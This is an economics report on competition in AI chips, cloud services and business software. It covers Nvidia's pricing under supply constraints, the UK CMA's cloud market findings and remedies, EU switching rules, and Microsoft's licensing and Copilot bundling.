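Customers still want more than Nvidia can deliver. In August, Nvidia said that meeting customers' forecasts would double its sales in the next fiscal year, but that it could get only enough supplies to grow by about 70%. At those rates, about 15% of demand would go unmet. Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of that fiscal year, in January 2028.

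Nvidia has many unmet orders. A monopolist free to charge whatever it liked would normally raise its price until they disappeared. Nvidia may be holding its prices down to keep customers loyal, or to avoid giving them more reason to design their own chips. If so, potential competition is already restraining its prices.

High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, is one of the main bottlenecks. Kress described "extreme pricing conditions" in memory and said prices would rise further in 2027. In October 2026 the trade publication DIGITIMES attributed Samsung's record quarter to higher prices rather than more chips, and reported that Samsung expects no relief for buyers before 2028.

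The memory makers may have market power too. Jackson and Hogg warn that collusion becomes more likely as parts of the AI supply chain mature and their products become more alike. They also discuss an earlier cartel among makers of standard computer memory. The recent price rises alone don't show collusion, since strong demand and full factories would also cause them.

Higher memory prices are already reducing Nvidia's margin. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, the company expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the quarter to January 2027, on revenue of about $130 billion. That means roughly $4 billion more in direct costs than at a margin of 74.8%, and much of it presumably goes to memory makers.

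Nvidia has responded by raising its own prices. It said in August that the increases would take effect early in 2027 and that its margin would settle at 72% to 73%. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that some customers have received notice of price increases above 15% for AI servers.

Nvidia's expected margin roughly shows how much of the extra cost it is passing on. Suppose a system sells for $100 and its direct cost rises from $25.20 to $28.50. If Nvidia left the price unchanged, its margin would fall to 71.5%. If it raised the price by the same $3.30, the margin would be 72.4%, which is within the range it expects. To restore the old margin of 74.8%, it would have to raise the price by about 13%. Nvidia therefore seems to expect to raise prices by at least the dollar increase in cost, but not by enough to restore its old margin.

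These price rises fit both explanations. A firm with market power usually passes on part of a cost increase. A firm with a fixed supply can't do so if it already charges the most buyers will pay, because higher costs don't make buyers willing to pay more. But Nvidia had more orders than it could fill, so it had room to raise prices even if its supply was fixed, and demand has kept growing.

### How much competition there is from other chips

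Estimates of Nvidia's share depend on which chips they include. Akimitsu puts its share of accelerators at 86% in 2025. SOMO cites estimates that Nvidia still has more than 90% of the market for data-center graphics processors in 2026, with AMD and Intel falling behind. This excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which are not graphics processors, so the figure doesn't measure competition from the alternatives that matter most to Nvidia's largest customers.

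Jackson and Hogg explain that few companies design custom accelerators because the initial costs are very high and a specialized chip has fewer uses to spread them across. Among AI developers, only the largest technology firms have done it. Google can justify the expense because it can fill entire data centers with its own chips.

Nvidia's sales show some signs of this competition. In the quarter to July 2026, its data-center revenue from hyperscalers grew by 13% over the previous quarter, while revenue from other data-center customers grew by 25%. Sales to hyperscalers would be expected to grow more slowly if those companies were using more of their own chips. But the slower growth could also reflect the timing of Nvidia's deliveries, and the company expected hyperscalers' purchases to speed up again as it shipped more Vera Rubin systems.

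Even companies with their own chips keep buying from Nvidia. Amazon agreed in August to deploy another two million Nvidia graphics processors over about two years. Google also rents out Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Cloud companies may buy Nvidia's chips because the chips are better, because customers with CUDA programs ask for them, or because the companies can't make enough of their own.

Rivals can lower prices only so much today, because other advanced accelerators also need cutting-edge manufacturing and high-bandwidth memory, which are in short supply. If AMD gets more of these, Nvidia may get less, and the total number of accelerators may hardly change. More rivals would then give customers more choice without ending the shortage.

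Nvidia's advance purchases may leave less capacity for rival chip designers until suppliers build more factories. Nvidia has made large commitments to suppliers, most of them for the next three years, and Kress called them essential to its growth. These commitments encourage suppliers to build those factories, which eventually helps rivals too.

### Who keeps the scarcity rent

Scarcity can explain why AI chips are expensive, but it can't fully explain why Nvidia keeps so much of the money. Nvidia buys manufacturing and memory from other companies, which own the scarce factories and could charge more.

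Suppose an accelerator sells for $30,000 and its designer pays suppliers $10,000 to make it. If several designers had equally good products and customers could switch freely, the designers would bid against each other for the suppliers' limited capacity. The suppliers' prices would rise until the designers' margins covered little more than their research, and the suppliers would earn the scarcity rent.

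Nvidia must therefore have an advantage that other designers can't easily match. Its chips may do more with the same manufacturing capacity, or its customers may find it too costly to switch. Nvidia's suppliers may also be charging less than they could, because they are bound by long-term contracts or want to keep a valuable customer. Memory makers have begun to take a larger share of the rent, but with a margin above 70%, Nvidia would still keep most of it.

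Most plausibly, scarcity keeps prices high for now, and Nvidia's advantage over other chip designers lets it collect most of the resulting profit. The public evidence can't show how much of that advantage comes from better products and how much from lock-in, bundling or deals with customers. Nvidia's margin barely changed as its sales doubled, which is consistent with scarcity because demand grew just as fast.

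A better test will come when supply catches up. If Nvidia's margin is still above 70% then, regulators could examine its prices and contracts to help determine whether the reason is market power or a better product.

### Where the investigations stand

As of the latest reports on each inquiry, no American or French authority had announced a finding that Nvidia broke competition law. Hess (2026) reported in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* that a years-long Justice Department investigation into the company's broader practices was still under way in late October 2026. On November 12, Seyfferth (2026) summarized a report by the news outlet Semafor that three Justice Department matters, including an antitrust inquiry, could affect Nvidia.

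The department is also investigating whether Nvidia structured its deal with Groq to avoid a merger review, and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). Companies must report large mergers to regulators, who can try to block them, but buying a license and hiring staff doesn't normally trigger a review. Nvidia's license is non-exclusive and Groq still exists, so the department would have to show that the deal worked like a merger. It could seek fines if it finds wrongdoing, but is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. Nvidia says the deal promoted innovation and benefited consumers.

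Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for about $12.9 billion. In a separate review, the Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The platform hosts more than three million models and has over 18 million developers. If it made models easier to use on Nvidia's chips than on others, it could strengthen the lock-in that CUDA already creates.

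*輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reports that by October 29 the US Justice Department had not challenged Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face or publicly issued a "second request", a demand for more information that begins a deeper merger review. On December 4, Nvidia still planned to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Under the plan, Hugging Face would remain independent and would not favor Nvidia's hardware.

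French investigators searched Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 and later opened a case focused on the company. In July 2026 the head of investigations at France's antitrust regulator said they were "nearing the end" (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The official gave no date for a decision.

China's market regulator went further in September 2025, announcing a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the country's anti-monopoly law and the conditions under which China had approved its purchase of Mellanox. The regulator said it would continue investigating. Nvidia said it complied with the law.

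Reports of a formal European Commission antitrust case against Nvidia remain unconfirmed. But the Commission has reviewed several of Nvidia's acquisitions, and in 2021 it opened an in-depth investigation into the company's $40 billion bid for Arm, whose processor designs many chip companies use. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal, and Nvidia abandoned it in February 2022.

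## Whether cloud customers pay more because switching is hard

Cloud companies rent out Nvidia's chips, but most of their customers buy more ordinary services, such as storage, databases and web servers. If switching to another cloud would cost these customers too much, their provider could raise prices without losing them.

### What it costs to leave a cloud

Cloud providers have traditionally charged an "egress fee" when customers move data to another provider. Moving software is usually harder, because each provider has its own databases, login systems and other tools, and a program written for one cloud may need rewriting before it runs on another. Staff also have to learn the new system, and the customer may have to pay for both clouds during the move.

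Suppose a company spends £1 million a year on one cloud and could sign a three-year contract with another. The table shows what leaving might cost. The fee for moving data is realistic for an average British customer, but the other figures are illustrative.

| | With the fee | Without the fee | Without the fee, and with half the rewriting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for moving data out | £40,000 | £0 | £0 |
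| Rewriting software | £200,000 | £200,000 | £100,000 |
| Retraining staff | £60,000 | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Running both clouds during the move | £100,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Total | £400,000 | £360,000 | £260,000 |
| Price cut needed to break even | 13.3% | 12% | 8.7% |

If a rival offers the same services for 10% less, switching would save the company £300,000 over three years. Moving would cost £400,000, so the company stays. Abolishing the egress fee wouldn't change its decision, but making the software much easier to move would.

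Discounts can also discourage a customer from moving part of its work. Many large customers promise to spend a minimum amount in return for lower prices. Suppose the company's £1 million bill includes a 6% discount for such a promise, and a specialist provider offers to do a fifth of the work for 20% less. Moving that work would save £40,000. But the company would spend less than it promised and lose the discount on the remaining £800,000, which would cost it about £51,000.

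Customers who are locked in don't necessarily pay more over the whole time they use a cloud, because a provider that expects to profit from them later has a reason to offer them a bargain at the start, such as credits for free computing. Competition for new customers can also protect existing ones if both pay the same list prices. Whether the early bargains make up for higher prices later depends on how hard providers compete for new business.

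### What the UK investigation found about switching

The most detailed evidence comes from Britain. Ofcom, the communications regulator, concluded in its *Cloud services market study final report* that providers competed mainly for customers who were new to the cloud. In October 2023 it referred the market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which can require companies to hand over internal documents, customer records and management accounts.

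An independent group at the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the cloud market for almost two years and published its decision on July 31, 2025. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) covered infrastructure services, which provide basic computing, storage and networking, and platform services, which provide tools for building and running applications. British customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024, and their spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020.

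Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the market for infrastructure services. The CMA gives ranges to protect confidential data. Even if each company had only 30%, their shares alone would produce an HHI of 1,800, which is the US threshold for high concentration and well above Akimitsu's figure of 1,410 for cloud infrastructure. Platform services were less concentrated, with Microsoft at 20% to 30% and AWS at 10% to 20%. Google had only 5% to 10% of each market.

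Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. Large customers were more likely to use several clouds, but they usually spent most of their cloud budget with one provider. The low switching rate doesn't prove that switching is hard, because satisfied customers stay too. But many customers told the CMA that the costs of switching or using several clouds outweighed the benefits.

The CMA's *Appendix M* estimates the egress fees that each British customer of AWS, Microsoft and Google would pay at list prices to move all of its stored data. The CMA didn't rely on what customers had actually paid, because low payments could mean either that the fees were low or that they were high enough to stop customers from moving. The estimated fees averaged less than 5% of a year's cloud spending in each year of a three-year contract. For customers who had to pay the whole fee at once, the average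 was up to 5% to 10% of a year's spending, depending on the provider. The smallest customers faced the highest fees relative to their spending.

AWS and Microsoft objected that many customers negotiate discounts. They also wanted the CMA to give large customers more weight in the average, which would have lowered it. The CMA replied that it wanted to know what customers of different sizes would face. It acknowledged that ignoring discounts made the fees look too high, but said other choices made them look too low. For example, it compared the fees with a customer's entire cloud bill, even though a customer might want to move only a service that stores a lot of data.

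Fees this small can't explain why so few customers switch. The CMA called them one barrier among several, including incompatible services, slow connections between clouds and a shortage of skilled staff. It found that discounts for committed spending were widespread but didn't harm competition, because rivals could profitably match them. That is plausible when AWS and Microsoft compete for a customer's whole business, but the example above shows why the discounts may be harder to match for a specialist that can take over only part of it.

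### Whether high returns mean high prices

Price trends don't show whether customers overpay. The CMA's *Appendix F* reports that most of the Microsoft cloud products it studied became cheaper after inflation between 2018 and 2022, but that 30% to 50% of the products in each major service became more expensive. Most Google products became slightly cheaper between 2020 and 2023. AWS's data were not comparable. The CMA gave these results little weight because it hadn't adjusted them for quality, and because a provider's costs may fall faster than its prices.

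The CMA relied more on profits. In *Appendix E*, it divided each cloud business's yearly operating profit by the capital invested in it, such as data centers and servers. Competition should push this return down toward the cost of capital, the yearly percentage return that investors require, so the CMA compared the two.

The CMA put the cost of capital at 10% to 14%. It calculated AWS's return in several ways, because the accounts don't show exactly how much capital the business uses. The table gives two of them:

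| AWS's return on capital | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assets minus estimated short-term debts and bills | 37% | 37% | 32% | 28% | 30% |
| All assets, the CMA's lowest estimate | 28% | 29% | 26% | 23% | 26% |

Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, had earned returns of more than 20% on every measure for three years. These figures are worldwide because the companies don't keep separate accounts for Britain.

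By a rough calculation, AWS could have charged 17% less in 2024 and still earned a 14% return, the highest estimate of its cost of capital, if its costs and sales had stayed the same. It made an operating profit of $40 billion that year, or 37% of its revenue. On the lowest estimate of its return, it would have needed a profit of about $21.5 billion to earn 14%. The other $18 billion or so was about 17% of revenue. The same calculation for 2023 gives about 11%.

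These percentages don't measure how much lock-in raises prices, because some of the extra profit may come from AWS starting early and running its data centers well. Building a rival cloud is also expensive, which would protect AWS's profits even if customers could leave for free.

Returns also look higher when the figures include only firms that succeeded. Google's cloud business lost money every year until 2023. Assuming that servers will last longer also makes returns look higher, because it lowers the costs a company reports each year. When Google extended the assumed life of its servers from four years to six, its cloud business's loss for 2022 went from 11% of revenue to 7% under the new assumption. AWS and Microsoft have also lengthened their estimates of server life.

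Still, temporary scarcity can't be the main explanation, because AWS's return has been above 20% every year since 2016, long before AI caused a shortage of computing capacity. The returns also reflect any discounts AWS gave to new customers, so those discounts evidently didn't use up its extra profits, even in a fast-growing market with many new customers to compete for.

The CMA concluded that both companies had significant market power, but never estimated how much customers overpaid. The figure of £500 million a year comes from an illustration in its decision, which shows what customers would overpay if prices were 5% above the competitive level. The CMA didn't say that they were. Under that assumption, customers spent £10.5 billion on services that would have cost £10 billion at competitive prices.

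The decision doesn't cover wages, and the CMA didn't measure how much of any saving businesses would pass on to consumers. The effects on wages and consumer prices would probably be small. If cloud services make up 3% of a company's costs, a 5% fall in their price lowers its total costs by 0.15%. Even AWS's $18 billion of extra profit, some of which came from customers abroad, was less than 0.1% of US income. Overcharging by cloud companies could therefore explain only a very small part of the fall in labor's share of income.

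### How Amazon and Microsoft responded

ITPro's *'Misses the mark'* reported that both companies criticized the final decision. Microsoft said the CMA had overlooked record investment and rapid change driven by AI. In an earlier reply to the CMA, Microsoft argued that generative AI had transformed every technology market since Ofcom set the inquiry's scope in 2022.

The CMA noted that large investments can benefit customers but can also deter smaller rivals, which have higher average costs. Record investment therefore doesn't show that customers have a good choice of providers.

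A stronger argument is that AI may already have made the CMA's 2025 findings out of date. The CMA found that AI had not yet materially changed competition between clouds. Only a small number of customers, mainly AI developers, rented infrastructure built on accelerators, and AI played a limited role in most customers' choice of provider. But the CMA expected AI to become more important.

AI could also make switching easier. The CMA said in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) that it expected coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision, to reduce the work of switching at least somewhat. In the example above, halving the cost of rewriting software lowers the price cut needed to attract the customer by more than three percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for abolishing the egress fee. Customers would still have to test the new system, retrain staff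 and avoid interruptions.

AWS also disputed the profit comparison, arguing that the CMA should have estimated AWS's cost of capital from Amazon's own tax rates and share price movements. The CMA tried this with newer data and got a range of 9.7% to 14.6%, still far below AWS's returns.

### Voluntary commitments in place of an investigation

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board prioritize investigations into whether AWS and Microsoft should have "strategic market status" in cloud services. This status would let the CMA impose binding rules on how the two companies treat customers and rivals.

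On March 31, 2026, the board announced that it would not open those investigations for now. It said it could act faster by accepting voluntary changes from both companies and investigating Microsoft's business software instead. That investigation could also deal with the higher prices Microsoft charges rival clouds for some of its software. According to Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services*, the government's instruction to focus on economic growth also influenced the decision.

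AWS and Microsoft agreed to several changes:

- Customers who leave a cloud, or stop using even one of its services, can move their data out for free for at least 180 days. AWS had previously allowed 90 days and Microsoft 60.
- British customers who use several clouds at once pay no more than cost to move data between them.
- Both companies will connect their data centers directly to each other's and to Google's, which reduces the engineering work of using several clouds.
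- Customers and competitors can formally ask for features that help different clouds work together.

Microsoft and AWS had already been offering free data transfers to departing customers since March 2024, so the new terms mainly removed restrictions. According to the CMA's *Appendix N*, Microsoft's original program covered only customers who left Azure completely, and they could claim the money back only after canceling all their subscriptions. AWS's program gave customers enough credit to move their data once, but some need to move it several times while they run both clouds.

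Critics doubt that the changes will do much. Hogg and Bulla (2026) argue in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* that ending egress fees is harmless but does little for competition, and that lawmakers should look at how cloud companies bundle their products. An executive at Civo, a small British cloud provider that abolished all its egress fees in 2024, said voluntary commitments were difficult to enforce. But Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, called the decision "perfectly sensible and pragmatic", according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*.

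The new terms on fees are easier to enforce than the technical changes. AWS and Microsoft agreed to write them into British customers' contracts, so a customer could enforce them without the CMA. A promise to develop better tools for managing several clouds is harder to turn into a contractual right, but those tools probably matter more than the fees.

The CMA said in March that the effect of the changes remained to be seen. In October, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud switching* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that both companies had connected their data centers to rivals' and begun offering AI tools that help customers move. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems from one cloud to another. It plans another review in spring 2027 and hasn't ruled out a full cloud investigation.

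In November the CMA asked developers for evidence about two of the technical barriers. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) describes the questionnaire, which covers identity and access management (controls over who can use a system) and Kubernetes (widely used software for running applications across many machines). Replies were due on December 3, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026).

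### European rules on switching

Since January 2024, the European Union's Data Act has barred all cloud providers from charging customers more than the direct cost of switching. From January 12, 2027, they can't charge for switching at all. Customers who use several clouds at once may still have to pay the cost of moving data between them.

The law has already helped customers outside the EU. Google, AWS and Microsoft introduced free switching worldwide within about two months of the first rules taking effect, and Microsoft said it did so in response to the law. IBM, by contrast, planned to limit its charges to what it costs IBM for customers in the EU but not in Britain.

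The Data Act also deals with technical barriers. To comply, AWS published the formats in which customers can export their data from its more than 200 services. AWS and Microsoft have said British customers will benefit from the common technical standards they adopt under the law. These standards could reduce lock-in more than the ban on fees if they make enough of a customer's software portable.

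The European Commission has also opened investigations into whether Amazon and Microsoft should be designated "gatekeepers" for cloud services under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act. That status would bring them additional obligations, much as strategic market status would in Britain. In March 2026, the CMA listed the investigations among several foreign inquiries into cloud computing and business software.

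### Investments that return as cloud revenue

Like Nvidia, cloud companies can secure customers by investing in them. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The agreements required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The cloud companies also received a share of the developers' revenue or profits, and some rights to be consulted or to limit dealings with competitors.

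Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which agrees to spend $3 billion of it on the investor's cloud. If providing those services costs $2 billion, the cloud business reports $3 billion in revenue and $1 billion in profit. The investor has paid out $6 billion for the investment and the services and received $3 billion back, so it has spent a net $3 billion and owns a stake that nominally cost $4 billion. The developer gets computing power it might not otherwise afford.

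Such deals could make a cloud business look more profitable than it is. The $3 billion counts as revenue, but the $4 billion investment doesn't count as a cost of the cloud business. The CMA's measure of AWS's capital also leaves out Amazon's long-term investments in other companies. The effect on the returns the CMA calculated up to 2024 was probably small, because access to AI models was still a relatively small part of cloud revenue, but it could be much larger in 2026.

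The Commission's staff were more concerned about competition, warning that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, reduce other startups' access to computing power and skilled engineers, and give cloud companies confidential information about developers whose models compete with their own. A smaller cloud provider may be unable to win a developer's business even with lower prices, because it can't offer billions of dollars in funding.

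But a developer with several investors has more choice. Anthropic can compare Amazon's and Google's prices and chips, and neither company can count on keeping all of Anthropic's business. The staff report described how the partnerships could harm competition, but didn't establish that they had broken the law or raised prices for other cloud customers.

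## Whether Microsoft's position in office software raises prices and favors its own AI

Many organizations that rent computing from Amazon or Google still depend on Microsoft's software, so Microsoft can influence what they pay on those rival clouds. It can also add new products, such as its AI assistant Copilot, to packages that customers already buy. Regulators in several countries are looking at both practices.

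### How a license can move a customer to another cloud

Microsoft also supplies software to its main cloud rivals, Amazon's AWS and Google. Many business programs need Windows Server, Microsoft's operating system for servers, or SQL Server, its database software. AWS and Google pay Microsoft a wholesale fee when they rent out a machine with this software on it.

Customers with suitable Windows Server licenses can use them on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, at no extra licensing cost. They can't bring those licenses to AWS or Google, so they pay for the software again in the price of the rented machine. SQL Server licenses are easier to move.

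Suppose AWS can run a customer's servers for £60 a month and Azure for £65, and both clouds charge only what the servers and the license cost them:

| | Azure | AWS, same license fee | AWS, higher license fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | £65 | £60 | £60 |
| Windows license | £10 | £10 | £30 |
| Total | £75 | £70 | £90 |

If the license costs the same everywhere, the customer chooses AWS, which runs the servers more cheaply. If Microsoft charges £20 more for the license on AWS, Azure becomes £15 cheaper overall, so the customer moves there. Azure could then raise its price by almost £15 without losing the customer. If the customer stayed with AWS anyway, Microsoft would collect the extra £20. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs.

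In July 2025, the CMA concluded that Microsoft's licensing was reducing competition in the British cloud market. For some products, the wholesale price AWS and Google paid could be higher than the retail price Microsoft charged some of its own cloud customers. AWS and Google passed at least part of this cost on to their customers. Their estimated profit margins on services that used Microsoft's software were consistent with "partial foreclosure", meaning they could still compete for customers of those services, but less effectively.

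The CMA kept the exact price gaps confidential, but its *Appendix T* compares the cost of the license with Azure's prices. For each British customer that spent at least $10,000 on Azure in 2024, the CMA calculated what the customer's use of Windows Server would have cost at the wholesale prices AWS pays. On average, this was between 50% and 80% of what customers spent on Azure's Windows machines, depending on their size. If the license cost 60% of Azure's price, AWS could match that price only if it could provide the machine itself for the remaining 40%.

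The same license cost was only 5% to 20% of customers' total spending on Azure, so it matters less to a company that picks one cloud for everything than to one that chooses a cloud for each program. The CMA gave more weight to values between these extremes because most customers fall between the two cases.

Microsoft replied that the right to transfer licenses was becoming less important, since the share of Azure's British Windows Server customers that used it fell from 40–50% in 2020 to 20–30% in 2023. The CMA pointed out that transferred licenses covered 40–50% of Windows Server use on Azure in 2024, up from 30–40% in 2022, and that the customers that used them accounted for 70–80% of Azure spending. Both sets of figures can be right if large customers transfer licenses and small ones mostly don't. The CMA's figures are more relevant to competition, because large customers bring in most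 of the revenue.

Microsoft also called the comparison meaningless because customers compare the combined price of a machine and its software, not the price of the license alone. This is a fair objection to comparing two license fees, since the percentage gap between them could be large even if the license were a trivial part of the bill. But in its other calculation, the CMA compared the license fee with what customers paid for the whole machine, and the fee was clearly not a trivial part of that price.

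The CMA also found that customers used some of Microsoft's software far more on Azure than on AWS or Google, and it attributed the difference at least partly to licensing. This evidence is weaker, because customers might also expect Microsoft's software to run best on Azure. The CMA made a good case that rivals face higher costs but, as with its other cloud findings, did not estimate how much customers overpay.

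European cloud companies had complained about the same practice for years. Their trade group, CISPE, filed a complaint with the EU in 2022 and later settled with Microsoft, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft to face UK competition probe over business software practices*. Other industry groups criticized the settlement. In March 2026, the CMA said it had seen no material progress on licensing in Britain.

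One possible remedy is to make Microsoft charge fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory prices, whichever cloud a customer uses. Equal prices alone might not help customers. In the example, Microsoft could equalize prices by raising the license fee on Azure to £30, and the customer would return to AWS and pay £90 instead of £75. The rule would therefore also have to limit the fee, and it is much harder for a regulator to judge what a reasonable fee is than whether prices are equal.

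### How a bundle changes what a rival must offer

Bundling works even when rivals' costs don't change. Suppose a company pays $39 a month per employee for office software. It values Microsoft's AI assistant at $12 and a rival's at $20. Microsoft charges $10 and the rival charges $15, so the company buys the rival's assistant, which is worth $5 more to it than the price.

Microsoft then includes its assistant in the office package, raises the price to $44 and stops selling the package without it. The customer now has an assistant it values at $12. Switching to the rival's assistant would add only $8 of value, so the rival has to cut its price from $15 to below $8 to keep the customer.

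The company now pays $5 more for an assistant worth $12, a gain of $7 instead of $5, so it is $2 better off than before. Regulators therefore can't assume that bundles are harmful. But the rival, which made the better product, may leave the market or stop improving that product, and Microsoft would then have less reason to keep the package cheap.

Microsoft has used a milder version of this strategy, in which customers can still buy everything separately. In May 2026 it launched Microsoft 365 E7, which costs $99 per user per month and combines its most complete office and security suite (E5, $60 from July), Copilot ($30), a tool for managing AI agents ($15) and extra identity software ($12). Bought separately, these would cost $117. A company that wants everything except Copilot would pay $87, so it can add Copilot for $12 instead of the $30 list price. An equally good rival would have to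 charge less than $12 to win this customer.

The effect is smaller for a company that wants only the E5 suite and an AI assistant. The two cost $90 separately, which is cheaper than E7, so a rival only has to charge less than $30 for its assistant.

Whether the $12 is a problem depends on what Copilot costs to run. An extra copy of Word costs Microsoft almost nothing, but an AI assistant uses computing power every time someone asks it a question. An equally efficient rival could match the price and still make money if serving a typical user costs $8 a month, but not if it costs $15. Outsiders don't have the figures needed for this test, but regulators can demand them.

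### What happened to the price of office software

Microsoft began selling Copilot to large businesses in November 2023 as a $30 addition to their office software. It has since put a more limited AI chat tool into the standard packages. In December 2025 it announced higher list prices for several of them, and said that it had added AI, security and management features:

| US list price per user per month | Before July 2026 | From July 2026 | Increase |
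|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Business Basic | $6.00 | $7.00 | 17% |
| Microsoft 365 Business Standard | $12.50 | $14.00 | 12% |
| Microsoft 365 E3 | $36.00 | $39.00 | 8% |
| Microsoft 365 E5 | $57.00 | $60.00 | 5% |

The smallest businesses got the largest percentage increases. The prices of the two enterprise packages rose by less than general inflation since Microsoft's previous round of increases in March 2022. That doesn't prove the prices are competitive, and list prices don't include the discounts that large customers negotiate.

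The price increases are too small to have much effect on the national labor share. Microsoft had about 450 million paid business users worldwide in January 2026. If employers paid another $3 a month for each user, the total would be about $16 billion a year, or 0.05% of US income, and much of it would come from abroad.

Prices rose more for households. In January 2025, Microsoft added Copilot to its American consumer plans and raised the price of the Personal plan from $6.99 to $9.99 a month. In Australia, the Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159 a year, and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179.

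Australia's competition and consumer regulator sued Microsoft over these changes in October 2025. It alleged that Microsoft had told about 2.7 million subscribers that they could either accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Subscribers could also switch to a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but they saw this option only after they had started to cancel. Microsoft apologized the following month and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to the Classic plan.

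If all 2.7 million customers had paid the increase for a year without wanting Copilot, it would have cost them A$108 million to A$135 million. The true cost is lower because some did want it. Although the case concerns misleading statements rather than competition, it suggests that offering customers the old package at the old price, and counting how many choose it, would be a simple test of whether they value a bundled assistant.

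### The case for an integrated assistant

Microsoft's main defense is that its products work better together. An assistant that can read a worker's email, calendar and files can help prepare for a meeting without anyone copying documents into a separate program. If it follows the permissions the customer has already set, it also won't show an employee's salary to a colleague who isn't allowed to see it. The customer's technical staff have one system to secure and one supplier to call when something fails.

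The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) accepts that integration can improve efficiency, security and performance, and that bundles can offer customers convenience and discounts. The CMA is concerned that Microsoft may give its own products better access to data and software interfaces than it gives competitors. A rival assistant could offer many of the same benefits if it could reach the same files under the same permissions. The benefits of integration therefore justify connecting Copilot closely to Office, but not, by themselves, giving rivals worse access.

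The CMA is also concerned about default settings and features that learn from their users. If an assistant improves the longer a company uses it, the one switched on by default could gain a lasting advantage, even if it was no better than its rivals at the start.

### The UK investigation of Microsoft's business software

The CMA opened its investigation on May 14, 2026, to decide whether Microsoft should have strategic market status in business software. The rules that come with this status don't require proof that the company has broken the law. According to The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft*, the three earlier cases, which concerned Google's search engine and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google, all ended in designation.

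The case covers five types of product that British organizations use, and the CMA gave these ranges when it opened the investigation:

| Product | Use or revenue in the UK |
|---|---|
| Office software, including Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams | 20–30 million users |
| Windows for personal computers | 15–25 million users; $0.5–1 billion a year |
| Windows Server | 30–40% of operating system use on Azure |
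| SQL Server | $0.5–1 billion a year, including packages that contain it |
| Security software | 20–30 million users; $1–1.5 billion a year |

The CMA proposed treating the five products as a single "ecosystem" because organizations combine them to create a working environment. Grouping them would allow rules for all five, although Microsoft's position looks much weaker in servers than in office software. Even on Microsoft's own cloud, most computing runs on operating systems other than Windows Server. The CMA would have to show that the links between the products protect Microsoft from competition.

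To designate Microsoft, the CMA must find that the company has a position of strategic significance and, looking at least five years ahead, "substantial and entrenched" market power. The CMA commissioned research on how customers buy software and whether they could switch, and planned to study Microsoft's profits.

On October 16, 2026, the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft for all five types of product. It attributed Microsoft's strength to barriers to switching, including commercial practices and integration advantages that encourage customers to adopt more of its products (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). More than a million British businesses and public bodies use the software (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*).

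The CMA plans to investigate whether customers can freely choose the best AI tools and whether other AI companies can compete with Copilot on equal terms, though the proposal doesn't find that Microsoft has unfairly favored Copilot. The CMA may also examine cloud licensing, connections with other companies' products, and security software, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026).

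The CMA has not made a final decision. Its web page on the proposal has been labeled "consultation outcome" since December 2, but only the consultation has ended. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) includes the responses and says the CMA will consider them before making its decision, which is due by February 13, 2027.

Some groups want the CMA to move faster. In its June response to the opening of the case, the Coalition for Fair Software Licensing, a campaign group, asked for rules on licensing, bundling and connections with rival products "without delay". It argued that AI will push companies to move their remaining systems to the cloud soon, and that Microsoft's license terms will influence which cloud they choose. Since cloud customers rarely switch providers, a rule introduced after they have moved would help them much less.

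### The European precedent and the American inquiry

The closest precedent for Copilot is Teams, Microsoft's program for workplace chat and video calls. Slack, a competitor, complained to the EU in 2020 that Microsoft was bundling Teams with its office software. In September 2025, the European Commission accepted Microsoft's legally binding commitments to sell its office packages without Teams at a lower price, make rival programs work better with its software, and let customers take their data with them. Microsoft applies the commitments worldwide, but British authorities can't enforce them.

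Such a remedy works only if the discount is large enough. In the bundling example, the rival had to charge less than $8 because the customer saved nothing by giving up Microsoft's assistant. If the package without the assistant were $5 cheaper, the rival could charge up to $13. A discount of 50 cents would raise the limit to only $8.50. The remedy can also come too late. Microsoft made its commitments five years after Slack's complaint, when many companies had long since settled on Teams.

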